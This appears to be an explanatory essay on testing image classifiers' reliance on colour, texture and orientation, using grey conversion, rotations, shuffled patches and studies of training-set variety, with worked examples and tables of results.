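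The percentages also leave out images that the network got right only in grey. In the earlier example of 50 images, the network got 40 right in colour and 34 in grey, with 31 right both times. The method of Wagner and colleagues gives 31/40, or 77.5%, although accuracy fell only to 34/40, or 85%, of its original level. This hardly matters for redbones, where no image stayed correct in grey, but it makes moderate losses look larger than the drop in accuracy.

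### Training without colour

If unfamiliarity is the concern, the obvious remedy is to train a network on grey images. There are then four combinations of training and testing. For lemons, the class accuracies might be:

| | Tested in colour | Tested in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in colour | 84% | 40% |
| Trained in grey | 70% | 76% |

The top row is the usual test with grey copies, and it gives a drop of 44 points. The bottom right shows how well a network can recognise lemons if it has never had colour to work with. The bottom left shows how much colour disturbs a network that has never seen any. (This last figure requires a network with three input channels. If the software converts every image to grey first, the bottom two figures will be the same.)

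The grey-trained network splits the 44 points into two parts:

84 − 40 = (84 − 76) + (76 − 40) = 8 + 36

A network loses 8 points when it has no colour but has been trained on grey images. The remaining 36 points could come from the colour-trained network's unfamiliarity with grey images, from its reliance on colour, or from both. For example, it might have learned to recognise lemons by their yellow and never learned their shape well. It would then fail on grey images, while the grey-trained network would succeed because it had to learn the shape.

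The bottom left figure gives a rough idea of the effect of unfamiliarity. The grey-trained network can't have learned to use yellow, so its loss of 6 points on colour images comes from the unfamiliar input. If unfamiliarity affected the colour-trained network about as much on grey images, it would explain only a small part of the 36 points. But the effect may not be the same in both directions.

Xie and Richmond (2018) trained a network on a grey version of ImageNet and found little loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that colour is replaceable for the task as a whole. Shapes, textures and differences in brightness evidently contain most of the information needed to tell the classes apart. Someone choosing a training set for grey cameras could reasonably rely on this result alone.

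A network trained on colour images may rely on colour to recognise a class even if a network trained on grey images can recognise that class from other features. So a grey-trained network that recognised lifeboats perfectly would not undermine the finding that GoogLeNet stopped recognising most of them when colour was removed.

Overall accuracy can also hide large losses in a few classes. If 20 of the thousand ImageNet classes each lost 40 points and the others lost nothing, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points. Classes such as green snakes could be among those 20. If a network trained on grey images still does badly on a class, colour may well have no substitute there, although outlines lost in the conversion to grey could also explain the result.

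Less drastic changes to training also affect how much a network relies on colour, even when the classes and test images are the same. Singh and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet handled grey and swapped images better than networks trained from scratch. Randomly changing colours during training further reduced dependence on colour, but did not improve accuracy on natural images.

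### Colour compared with texture and shape

A drop is easier to judge when compared with the drops that other alterations cause, or with people's performance. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks and three people on 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and then chose a category. On grey images, accuracy fell by 4.81 points on average for the networks and 1.88 for the people.

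The difference between the networks and the people is less clear than it looks from the averages. AlexNet, the oldest network, lost 7.72 points, while VGG-16 lost 3.79 and GoogLeNet 2.90. The three people lost 0.47, 1.25 and 3.91 points, so one person lost more than either VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. A rough 95% interval for the people's average loss runs from about 0 to 4 points, which includes the average loss for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, about 3.3.

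GoogLeNet lost 2.90 points here but 60 points on fruit in the other study from 2017. The difference may arise because the 16 categories contain no food, and because a group-level score doesn't count confusions between similar classes in the same group. The test images came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably seen the colour versions before, which could have raised their accuracy in colour.

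Burgert and colleagues used the same 16 categories in 2025, with twenty people and more recent networks. Besides removing colour, they smoothed away fine texture and, to disrupt local shape, cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. The figures below show accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Colour removed | Texture smoothed | Pieces shuffled |
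|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 96.1 | 91.0 | 60.6 |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9 | 76.1 | 21.7 |
| CLIP | 98.4 | 94.9 | 75.8 |

Removing colour did the least harm in every row. People lost almost nothing, and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, came close to them. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so their results differ because of training.

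However, these images were unusually easy. For most categories, the researchers chose the 50 photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. These photographs probably contain several strong clues to the class, so removing one clue may hurt classification less than it would in an ordinary photograph.

Their class-by-class analysis avoids this selection because it uses the whole ImageNet validation set and all thousand classes. In this analysis, a class relies more on texture than on colour if smoothing its images lowers its relative accuracy more than converting them to grey does. For a ResNet-50 with basic training, 77.6% of classes relied more on texture than on colour, and 94.2% relied more on local shape than on colour.

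The 77.6% depends on how strongly the researchers smoothed the images. Grey conversion removes all the hue and saturation, but the smoothing left about half the texture by their own measures. Stronger smoothing could have increased the number of classes that seemed to rely on texture. But smoothing also damaged the edges somewhat, so part of the apparent reliance on texture may be reliance on shape. The figure therefore reflects these two particular alterations, not a fixed property of the classes.

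In 22.4% of classes (224), colour mattered at least as much as texture. The researchers name six with unusually strong colour reliance, including "sunglass", but they don't rank all the classes, so the absence of food from the six isn't evidence that food classes are still recognised in grey images. "Sunglass" is a doubtful example because it is one of ImageNet's duplicate classes.

Colour matters more in some other kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five medical datasets, and removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of them. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Colour can be a direct sign of disease in skin or stained tissue, so a network may be right to use it there. Removing colour also lowered accuracy on satellite and aerial images, though the networks trained on those images relied especially on texture.

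Differences in training could explain part of the contrast with everyday photographs. The researchers trained the medical networks from scratch, while their main results for photographs come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch on photographs were more sensitive to the loss of colour than pretrained ones. But when the researchers repeated the medical tests with pretrained networks, the pattern stayed broadly the same, so training probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

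### Nine models from 2026

How much training can change the result is clearest in *The Shape of Events*, from September 2026. It compares nine models with the same design, ResNet-34, on the ImageNet validation images:

| Model | Colour (%) | Grey (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.90 | 62.45 | 11.45 |
| Imitates a colour-trained network | 74.72 | 62.97 | 11.75 |
| Imitates a grey-trained network | 74.60 | 69.51 | 5.09 |
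| Imitates a network trained on pure black and white | 64.81 | 56.20 | 8.61 |
| Imitates an event-camera network, with labels | 69.70 | 64.64 | 5.06 |
| Imitates an event-camera network, without labels | 53.50 | 52.58 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial training | 66.02 | 49.50 | 16.52 |
| Training with added noise | 74.35 | 63.32 | 11.03 |
| Training with altered textures | 72.18 | 62.53 | 9.65 |

An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it provides outlines but no colour. The models that imitate another network are trained to match that network's probabilities and, in most cases, the correct labels too.

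The second and third rows make the best comparison because both models learned by imitation with the same settings and are equally accurate on colour images. The model with a grey-trained teacher lost less than half as much accuracy on grey images as the other. That model appears to have received grey images itself during the imitation part of its training. If so, it trained on both colour and grey images, and its smaller drop could come from familiarity with grey as well as from using colour less.

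The model that learned to imitate an event-camera network without using any labels had the smallest drop, 0.92 points, but it started from only 53.50%. Ranking the models by drop alone would put it first, even though it was still about ten points less accurate than the baseline on grey images.

Adversarial training did worst on grey images, with a drop of 16.52 points. It protects against tiny changes to individual pixels, but removing colour changes the whole image in a consistent way. The researchers suggest that a network that can no longer rely on fine texture may rely more on other features, including colour.

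The comparison shows that the adversarially trained model depended heavily on colour, but it can't establish that adversarial training was the reason, because the training also differed in other ways. The other models trained for 120 passes through the data with a set of random image alterations, some of which affect colour. This model trained for 50 passes without those alterations.

A hue test supports the view that colour itself was involved. The researchers shifted the hue of the validation images in steps of 36 degrees and averaged the accuracy over all ten angles, including the original. The baseline averaged 61.8%, the event-camera model with labels 65.4%, and the adversarially trained model 50.6%. Hue shifts keep the boundaries between colours, so lost outlines can't explain the adversarially trained model's low accuracy on this test.

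A network that relies more on shape than on texture may still depend on colour. The model trained with altered textures saw additional copies of images in which a program had replaced the textures, and this made it rely much more on shape when shape and texture conflicted. But its accuracy on grey images and its average accuracy under hue shifts were almost the same as the baseline's.

These figures show that one design can lose from 1 to 17 points on grey images, depending on its training, although each model apparently comes from a single training run. All the figures are averages over a thousand classes, so they don't show which classes account for the difference.

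### When accuracy does not drop

Suppose a network can recognise a tennis ball by either its yellow-green colour or its fuzzy texture alone. It will label grey tennis balls correctly by their texture and smoothed ones by their colour. The network uses both features, but neither test shows a drop, so each test by itself would suggest that the network doesn't use the feature that was removed. Units inside the network may respond strongly to colour even though the network can label the ball correctly without them.

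Removing two features at once can uncover this. A less extreme network might give these accuracies:

| | Texture kept | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| In colour | 90% | 85% |
| In grey | 88% | 50% |

The drop is 2 points when colour is removed, 5 when the texture is smoothed, and 40 when both are done, which is 33 more than the two separate drops added together. This suggests that the network can use either colour or texture to make up for the loss of the other. On the smoothed images, removing colour causes a drop of 35 points, which is a much better indication of how useful colour can be to this network than the 2-point drop on the original images.

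Burgert and colleagues removed features in pairs, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and almost entirely lost when only colour remained. Colour alone is evidently not enough to recognise most objects, since a tennis ball and a lemon can be nearly the same yellow. But a feature that is useless alone can still help distinguish two objects of similar shape. The results are reported by dataset, so they don't show for which classes the networks rely on colour when another feature is missing.

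## Whether a quarter turn shows that a class depends on orientation

Converting an image to grey can erase outlines as well as colour, but a quarter turn only moves the pixels. Damage to the images therefore does not explain why GoogLeNet's accuracy on vehicles fell by 55 points on the rotated images.

A quarter turn is a very large change, so we can infer little from the drop about how a network handles a slightly tilted photograph. It also turns the background, so the drop may not be due to the object's orientation alone. A network can still recognise a class after the turn for reasons unrelated to having learned what the object looks like from several angles.

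### Why testers choose 90 degrees

At most other angles, the software must estimate pixel values. After a 10-degree turn, nearly every pixel of the new image corresponds to a point between pixels of the old one. Bilinear interpolation gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old values. Suppose the old image has stripes one pixel wide, alternately 0 and 1. A new pixel that falls halfway between the centres of two stripes becomes 0.5, while one that falls on the centre of a stripe keeps that stripe's value. Fine texture therefore blurs in some places and stays sharp in others.

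Empty corners are a bigger problem. If a square image with sides of length 1 is turned by 45 degrees inside its original frame, it reaches only 0.5 from the centre towards each corner of the frame, which is √2/2, or 0.707, away. This leaves an empty triangle of height 0.207 and area 0.207², or 0.043, in each corner. The four triangles together make up about 17% of the frame.

Cropping avoids the empty corners but discards part of the photograph. If a square image with sides of length 1 is turned by θ, the largest upright square that fits inside it has sides of 1/(cos θ + sin θ) and an area of 1/(1 + sin 2θ), which is half the original area at 45 degrees.

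| Angle | Share of the frame left empty | Share of the image kept by the largest upright square |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 7% | 75% |
| 30° | 15% | 54% |
| 45° | 17% | 50% |
| 90° | 0% | 100% |

Rotation can also leave traces that people can't see. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained networks to predict how far a photograph had been turned. JPEG files store photographs in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid that turns with the image. One model's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer saved the turned test images as JPEG files again, which adds an upright grid over the old one. In another test, Woehrer stamped a grid onto photographs, rotated 20 degrees from the content. Two models' predictions lined up with the grid on 97% of the images, though they were still in the correct quadrant for about 90%.

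Training a classifier on upright photographs does not teach it to use this cue, so the grid probably explains little of an ordinary accuracy drop. The grid matters more when the training images include rotated copies, or when researchers try to estimate the rotation angle from a network's features. A quarter turn avoids the problem because it leaves the grid unchanged.

Quarter turns have one small side effect, caused by the network's stride. Many ResNets begin with a layer that moves its filter two pixels at a time, centring it on rows and columns 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 222 of a 224-pixel image. A clockwise quarter turn moves row r to column 223 − r, so every even row becomes an odd column. The layer then centres its filters on pixels it previously skipped, as if the tester had also shifted the image by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift alone can change the predicted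 class. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that such a shift can also significantly change a newer, state-of-the-art model's representation of about 40% of test images.

A tester can measure this effect by shifting the upright images by one pixel and counting how many predictions change. ConvNeXt's first layer cuts the image into separate blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which line up again after a quarter turn, so the check is unnecessary for ConvNeXt.

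### Quarter turns and small tilts

A network that passes at 90 degrees may still fail at 10 or 45. The network with four detectors for keys, one for each quarter turn, might miss a key at 45 degrees because that angle is midway between the orientations of two detectors. Conversely, a network may recognise a bus in a slightly tilted photograph but fail when the image is turned 90 degrees.

Which angles to test depends on how the network will be used. A network that sorts scanned photographs needs testing at quarter turns, because photographs are often scanned sideways. Handheld cameras mostly produce small tilts. Satellite images can have any orientation, so testing only at quarter turns would miss most of the angles that matter.

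### Controls for corners and blur

A tester who wants to use other angles can put a circular mask on every image, including the upright ones. The largest circle in a square frame keeps π/4, or about 79%, of the area and shows the same part of the photograph at every angle, so changing corners can't cause a drop. However, the mask is unfamiliar to the network and may cut off the ends of a long object such as a bus.

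Filling the area outside the circle with the average colour of the training images makes the circle's edge less noticeable than filling it with black. Networks commonly subtract this average from their input, so the filled area becomes zeros. The edge is still visible wherever the photograph is much lighter or darker than the average.

Neither measure deals with blur. For that, the upright images need a similar amount of interpolation. One way is to turn each image by 30 degrees and then back again, which leaves it upright but interpolates it twice (so it will be slightly more blurred than the turned copy). The results for a class of 50 images might be:

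| Copy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|
| Upright, untouched | 84% |
| Upright, masked | 78% |
| Upright, masked and blurred | 76% |
| Turned by 30 degrees, masked | 52% |

The drop from the first row to the last is 32 points, but 8 of those points occur without any change of orientation, so the turn accounts for about 24.

Testers who crop instead of masking should crop the upright images in the same way. At 45 degrees, the network receives half the photograph, enlarged by a factor of 1.41, and the missing surroundings or the larger size could affect the result.

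### Accuracy over a range of angles

In an early experiment of this kind, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) shifted, rotated and resized five photographs by increasing amounts and measured how far the features in the bottom and top layers moved from those of the original image. It found that the output was generally not invariant to rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry, and gave an entertainment centre as its example. But an entertainment centre is rectangular, so it can look the same only at certain angles. Five photographs are also too few to support conclusions about classes.

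A larger test used image retrieval, in which a program must find other photographs of the scene in a query image. Chandrasekhar, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *A practical guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for image instance retrieval*, used 500 holiday photographs as queries and rotated them in steps of 10 degrees. They cropped all the images to a circle and filled the rest with the average colour. Retrieval worsened steeply beyond 10 degrees with features from any of the tested layers of a 16-layer network.

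A useful control is the comparison with an older method, which describes small patches around distinctive points and measures each patch relative to its own orientation. The older method's performance barely changed as the query images were rotated, so the rotated images still contained enough information to find the right match. Blur and masking therefore can't be the main reason the network failed.

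Retrieval is a stricter test than classification, though, because it compares the features themselves. A steep fall beyond 10 degrees here doesn't imply that a classifier would start to mislabel photographs at that angle.

Bunne and colleagues tested classification directly, with AlexNet and a ResNet. For most classes, the average probability of the correct class fell sharply as the images turned. For objects they call axisymmetric, it fell and then recovered at 180 degrees, and for oranges the curve stayed flat. Both networks behaved similarly.

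Twofold rotational symmetry explains that recovery better than mirror symmetry does. An object with twofold rotational symmetry looks the same after a 180-degree turn. The letters S and H both have it, even though S has no mirror axis. The letter A is symmetric about a vertical axis but looks different upside down.

If a class recovers at 180 degrees but not at 90, the shape of the object is a better explanation than the disappearance of the empty corners and interpolation, because both are also absent at 90 degrees.

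### The smallest change that alters the answer

Curves like these average over many images at each angle. Another approach is to find, for each image, the angle at which the network fails. Quiroga and colleagues note that this treats the transformation as an attack on the network and measures how strong the attack must be to succeed.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, search for the smallest transformation that changes the predicted class. Their score for an image I is

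Δ(I) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, over all transformations τ for which f(τ(I)) ≠ f(I)

where f is the predicted class, e is the transformation that does nothing, and ‖I‖ is the overall size of the pixel values. The distance d adds up how much the image changes over many small steps on the way from e to τ. A simple comparison of the first and last images wouldn't do. Once a thin object has moved far enough to no longer overlap its old position, moving it further makes no difference to that comparison.

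For rotation alone, the distance is the angle multiplied by how fast the pixels change per degree. Suppose one image changes by 0.02 of its size per degree and gets a new label at 30 degrees, while a more detailed image changes by 0.05 per degree and gets a new label at 12 degrees. Both score 0.6, so the score alone can't be converted into degrees. The score does account for symmetry, because a plain disc doesn't change as it turns and its distance is zero at every angle.

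Accuracy on upright images appears to be a poor predictor of invariance. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network and a classifier with built-in invariance (a scattering transform) had nearly equal error rates, 0.7% and 0.8%. The network's invariance scores were 1.7 for shifts and 1.9 for combined rotation and resizing, while the scattering classifier's were 2.1 and 1.8. On small colour photographs, adding a third layer to a network reduced its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised its invariance score strongly.

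Fawzi and Frossard's search moved in steps of 9 degrees, so it couldn't find the exact angle at which a prediction changed. They also filled the corners left empty by rotation with black, and some predictions may have changed because of the black corners rather than the new orientation.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared average and worst-case results on the same images. They tried 31 angles, from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2, and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at every angle. They tested ResNet-50 networks with three kinds of training on ImageNet:

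| Training | Upright (%) | Random angle (%) | Worst of 31 angles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96 | 67.90 | 44.98 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 65.96 | 69.28 | 47.25 |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 76.14 | 73.74 | 61.06 |

The standard network lost 8 points of accuracy on average and 31 in the worst case. About 41% of the images it labelled correctly when upright were mislabelled at one or more angles. When the researchers also tried 25 shifts of up to 24 pixels, for 775 combinations of angle and shift, its accuracy fell to 31.42%.

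Worst-case accuracy depends on how many angles the tester tries. Suppose each angle has a 5% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. The average drop is 5 points, but the chance of at least one error across 31 angles is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. Real errors at neighbouring angles aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but adding angles can still lower worst-case accuracy and can never raise it. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of angles.

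Engstrom and colleagues also found that the angles at which a network misclassifies an image are scattered. The network may label an image correctly at 4 degrees, wrongly at 6 and correctly again at 8. This pattern looks more like the instability that one-pixel shifts cause than a need for the object to be upright. Without any rotation, the worst of the 25 shifts reduced the standard network's accuracy to 60.42%. A steady decline in average accuracy is therefore better evidence than a single bad angle that a class depends on orientation. Worst-case accuracy is the better measure for someone who needs the classifier to be reliable.

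To check whether lost corners explained their results, the researchers placed each photograph on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on these images. Accuracy at the worst angle was even lower, at 23.81%, so the loss of content is not the main cause. But the canvas introduces another artefact, a visible border that tilts with the photograph. With the canvas, the worst shift reduced accuracy to 28.03%, far below the earlier 60.42%, so the networks had apparently learned to rely on where the border was.

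### Three reasons a class may survive

If a class keeps its accuracy after a quarter turn, the object may look the same when turned, like an orange. The network may also have learned several orientations, which could be the case for beetles photographed from above. Or texture and colour alone may be enough to identify the class, which is how Alsallakh and colleagues explained the result for zebras.

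"Learned invariance to orientation" usually means only the second of these. Accuracy on turned copies can't distinguish it from the others, but two further measurements can.

To check for symmetry, a tester can trace the object's outline, turn it and measure the overlap, dividing the area that the two outlines share by the area that they cover together. A disc scores 1 at every angle. A rectangle three times as long as it is wide scores 1 at 180 degrees. At 90 degrees the two rectangles share 1 unit of area and cover 5, so it scores 0.2. (An outline ignores markings inside the object, so a clock face would count as more symmetric than it is.)

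To check whether texture and colour suffice, the tester can cut the upright image into squares and shuffle them, as Burgert and colleagues did. This destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture and all of the colour. The three explanations then predict different results for classes that survive a quarter turn:

| Explanation | Overlap with its own turned outline | Accuracy on shuffled images |
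|---|---|---|
| The object looks the same when turned | High | Low |
| The network learned several orientations | Low | Low |
| Texture and colour suffice | High or low | High |

If a round object also has a distinctive texture, the test can't show whether the network needs the shape or the texture. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the squares, so a low score is less informative than a high one.

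Texture can have an orientation too, as a zebra's stripes do. A quarter turn makes vertical stripes horizontal, so the network can identify a turned zebra by its stripes alone only if it recognises them in both directions. It may have learned to do so from images of upright zebras, whose stripes run roughly vertically on the body and horizontally on the legs. If so, it learned several orientations of the stripes, but not of the whole animal.

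Texture alone can be a strong cue for current networks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) gives accuracies on ImageNet images that retain mainly texture or mainly shape. The networks scored about 98% or more on the original images, so the test was easy. ConvNeXt-L scored 96.9% from texture and 83.8% from shape, and the older ResNet-18 scored 76.3% and 30.7%. Swin-L, a transformer, scored 93.7% and 70.2%. Networks may well still recognise many classes after a quarter turn because of their texture, but these averages don't show which ones.

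Hölzl and colleagues used a test that seems suited to finding symmetric classes. They trained a classifier to distinguish untouched images from images turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A quarter of the "turned" images were unchanged, so the best possible accuracy is about 87.5%, while guessing gives 50%. The classifier scored 87.6% on photographs of aircraft, which is effectively the maximum, and 50.2% on microscope images of tissue.

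The test measures whether a collection of images has a usual orientation, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that each image looks the same when turned. Photographs of beetles pointing in every direction would also give 50%, although every beetle has a head and a tail. The overlap test measures whether an individual object has an orientation.

Symmetry can also interfere with measurements of a network's internal features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) examines the features of ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer DINOv2 for 360 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The researchers chose a character with few symmetries because a digit such as 0 looks similar at several angles, which would make its features look similar at those angles too.

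### The background turns too

When a tester turns a photograph of a bus, the road and the sky turn with it. The network may have no trouble with a sideways bus but be misled by a vertical road. To separate the two, the tester can turn the object and the background independently. The class accuracies might be:

| | Background upright | Background turned |
|---|---|---|
| Object upright | 88% | 70% |
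| Object turned | 64% | 40% |

The usual test compares 88% accuracy on upright images with 40% on images given a quarter turn, a drop of 48 points. Turning only the bus lowers accuracy by 24 points, and turning only the background lowers it by 18. The remaining 6 points are lost only when both are turned.

Cutting out the bus leaves a hole and a visible edge, so the tester should also cut out the bus in the upright version and paste it back where it was. Turning a circular area around the bus is easier because it leaves no hole, but some of the road will turn with it.

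Computer-generated objects need no cutting. *Strike (with) a Pose* started from 100 correctly classified poses of each object and tried 100 new values for one rotation angle at a time. Only the object turned, so a turning background can't explain the errors, though a newly visible side of the object might.

### Recent networks

The most recent measurements cover newer networks and both small and large angles, but they don't include accuracy curves for individual ImageNet classes. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) tests a convolutional network and three variants at angles from 0 to 20 degrees. All four lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the angle. The changes that made the network more robust to shifts did not make it more robust to rotation, and one variant was less stable than the original.

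The standard ConvNeXt of Hölzl and colleagues often changed its predictions after a quarter turn, and their training experiments suggest that quarter turns are much harder to learn than small tilts. They trained ConvNeXt from scratch on nine datasets, with quarter turns or with tilts of up to 30 degrees added to the training images. Accuracy on upright images was:

| Dataset | No added rotation (%) | Quarter turns (%) | Tilts up to 30° (%) |
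|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 29.13 | 16.03 | 25.67 |
| Pets | 56.13 | 47.03 | 55.86 |
| Scenes | 35.79 | 25.05 | 32.09 |
| Food | 69.41 | 68.90 | 70.74 |
| Average of all nine | 57.3 | 49.5 | 55.3 |

Adding quarter turns lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, and adding tilts lowered them by 2.0. Part of the difference may arise because only about a quarter of the training images were upright when quarter turns were added, whereas the tilted images were all close to upright. Quarter turns barely lowered the score for food, as expected for plates photographed from above.

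Building rotation invariance into a network doesn't make it handle all angles equally well either. Karella and colleagues note that their network is invariant to rotation by any angle in theory, but only approximately so in practice, because images consist of separate pixels.

Transformers and convolutional networks can both learn to detect orientation accurately. Woehrer retrained 16 pretrained networks to predict the angle of a photograph. On a small set of 535 test photographs, the lowest average errors were 0.93 degrees for ConvNeXt V2 Base, 1.02 for the transformer Swin Base and 2.10 for the transformer ViT-Base. The JPEG grid may have helped some of these models. On a larger collection, with the grid suppressed, ConvNeXt V2 Base had an average error of 3.76 degrees. Because Woehrer retrained these networks for the task, the results don't show how much an ordinary classifier uses orientation.

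Models that answer questions about images have had more trouble. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify how far a photograph has been turned. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task with 1,000 photographs, it recognised upright images reliably throughout training, and its accuracy on upside-down ones rose to about 80%. But its accuracy on images turned by 90 degrees repeatedly rose as its accuracy on those turned by 270 degrees fell, and vice versa. The model could apparently tell that a photograph was on its side but not which way it had been turned. This isn't evidence that it would mislabel the object in the photograph.

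## Whether the training images explain which classes are invariant

Alsallakh and colleagues attributed the differences in invariance between classes to variety in the training images. They claimed that training on photographs that show a class in many colours or poses pushes the network towards features that ignore colour or pose.

Training changes the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Suppose half the chairs in the training set are red and half are blue. A unit that detects red helps with only half of them, while a unit that detects chair backs helps with all of them, so training should favour the second. If 95% of lifeboats are orange, a unit that detects orange helps with nearly all of them. But the network could also learn the lifeboat's shape, so a lack of colour variety allows it to rely on colour without forcing it to. Orange is also less useful if many other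 things in the training set are orange.

### Why looking afterwards isn't enough

Someone who already knows which classes failed can usually find something in the training images that seems to explain the failures. Suppose a researcher considers ten properties of the photographs, such as colour, background and lighting, and each has an independent 10% chance of fitting the scores by coincidence. The chance that at least one fits is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%.

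A researcher can avoid this problem by scoring every class for variety and predicting which classes will lose accuracy before running the test. But classes that differ in variety also differ in other ways. Beetles appear at many angles in the training images, but they also have a more compact shape than buses, and either property could explain why the network still recognises them after a quarter turn.

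It would be even better to change the variety for some classes and not others. For example, one could replace half the orange lifeboats in the training set with lifeboats of other colours, leave the tennis balls unchanged and train the network again. If the accuracy drop on grey copies then shrinks for lifeboats but not for tennis balls, variety is very likely the cause.

### Changing the variety

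Zhou and colleagues ran such an experiment with the rotated Japanese characters described earlier, where their networks were less invariant on the smaller classes. They rotated each training character by a random angle that stayed fixed throughout training, so a class with five examples showed the network only five angles. But the smaller classes also had fewer original characters. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a second dataset in which every class started from five characters and the larger classes contained more rotated copies of the same five. The networks were still less invariant on the smaller classes, and the same happened when the researchers varied background brightness or stroke thickness.

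This is good evidence that variety matters, although the larger classes still had more images in total, so the networks trained more on them. In the main experiment, showing the small classes more often late in training made the networks more invariant on them, but a clear gap remained, so repeating the same few angles evidently doesn't replace training on new ones. A stricter test would give every class the same number of images and change only the range of angles.

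In the experiment, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether invariance transfers between classes, and found that it transfers poorly. A network could in principle learn about rotation from a large class and apply it to a small one, since rotation affects every character in the same way. If networks did this well, varied photographs of beetles could make a network more invariant on images of buses, and differences in variety between classes would hardly matter. The training images can therefore explain which classes are invariant only if transfer is poor.

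They also tried to supply the missing variety by training a second network to imitate how images in the whole dataset varied, without telling it the classes, and using it to alter the training images. This made the classifiers more invariant to changes in background and stroke thickness on small classes. They didn't try it for rotation because they knew of no network of this type that had learned to rotate images. Average class accuracy on German traffic signs rose from 77.25% to 81.39% with their best training method, but there was no improvement on a collection of 8,142 species.

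*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) changed the variety within whole datasets. It used artificial images, so the researchers knew exactly which transformations the objects had undergone, such as shifts, resizing or inverted colours. The networks' performance on new tasks depended much more on whether the training images had provided the invariances those tasks required than on the number of training images or the network's design. This supports the idea that networks learn the invariances present in their training data, but it doesn't test differences between classes.

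### Variety in ImageNet

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, looked for the source of invariance in networks trained on ImageNet. They measured it in the features that a network passes to its final classifier:

Inv = (b − d) / b

where d is the cosine distance between the features of an image and its transformed copy, and b is the distance between the features of one image and the transformed copy of another, chosen at random. If b is 0.8 and d is 0.2, the invariance is 0.75.

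Researchers compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and of a vision transformer. Training made both more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation. The standard augmentation of random crops and flips added little beyond a slight gain in shift invariance. The researchers conclude that the photographs are the main source of invariance. The rotation result fits this, because most ImageNet photographs are upright and a network can benefit from using that. However, comparing trained with untrained networks measures the combined effect of the photographs and their labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the photographs.

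To measure variety in each class, they took pairs of images from the class, altered one of them, and calculated how much more similar the pair became:

Change = (s′ − s) / s

where s is the cosine similarity of the two images' features before the alteration and s′ is the similarity after it. If turning one photograph of velvet raises its similarity to another from 0.50 to 0.52, the change is 4%, which suggests that photographs of velvet differ in orientation.

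The best single transformation for the whole dataset raised similarity by only 0.02% on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. Choosing the best transformation separately for each class raised it by 3.36%, though choosing the best from a long list always inflates the result somewhat. Rotation worked best for textile-like classes such as velvet, wool and handkerchiefs. For 64% of classes, no geometric change, such as a shift or rotation, did better than leaving the image unchanged.

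Bouchacourt and colleagues also found that training mostly increased invariance to the transformations that often ranked among a class's top five. This result compares transformations, but testing the explanation of the 2017 results requires comparing classes. For example, if that explanation is correct, a network will be more invariant to rotation for velvet than for buses.

Their measure is also poorly suited to that comparison because it uses a trained network's features. If a network's features for velvet didn't change under rotation, the measure would be zero, however many angles the photographs showed. The measured variety could therefore be lowest in the classes where actual variety had made the network most invariant. The researchers reduced this problem by using a network trained without augmentation, but couldn't remove it.

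Asking people to judge the photographs mostly avoids this problem. For *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images, and 12,000 of the training images, with three typical images of the same class and marked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, background, colour and lighting. The training and validation images had similar distributions of factors, so the validation annotations are a reasonable guide to variety in the training images.

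Dogs varied more than other groups in pose and less in colour, while clothing and home appliances varied more in colour and pattern and less in pose. If variety in the training images explains invariance, grey copies should cause smaller drops for clothing than for dogs. The annotations already exist, so anyone could make this prediction before testing a new network.

They are less useful for predicting the effect of a quarter turn. "Pose" in ImageNet-X includes whether an animal faces left and whether the camera is in front of it or above it. A dog can vary in all these ways and still have its feet at the bottom of every photograph. (The typical images also came from a ResNet-50's most confident correct predictions, so the annotations aren't entirely independent of a network.)

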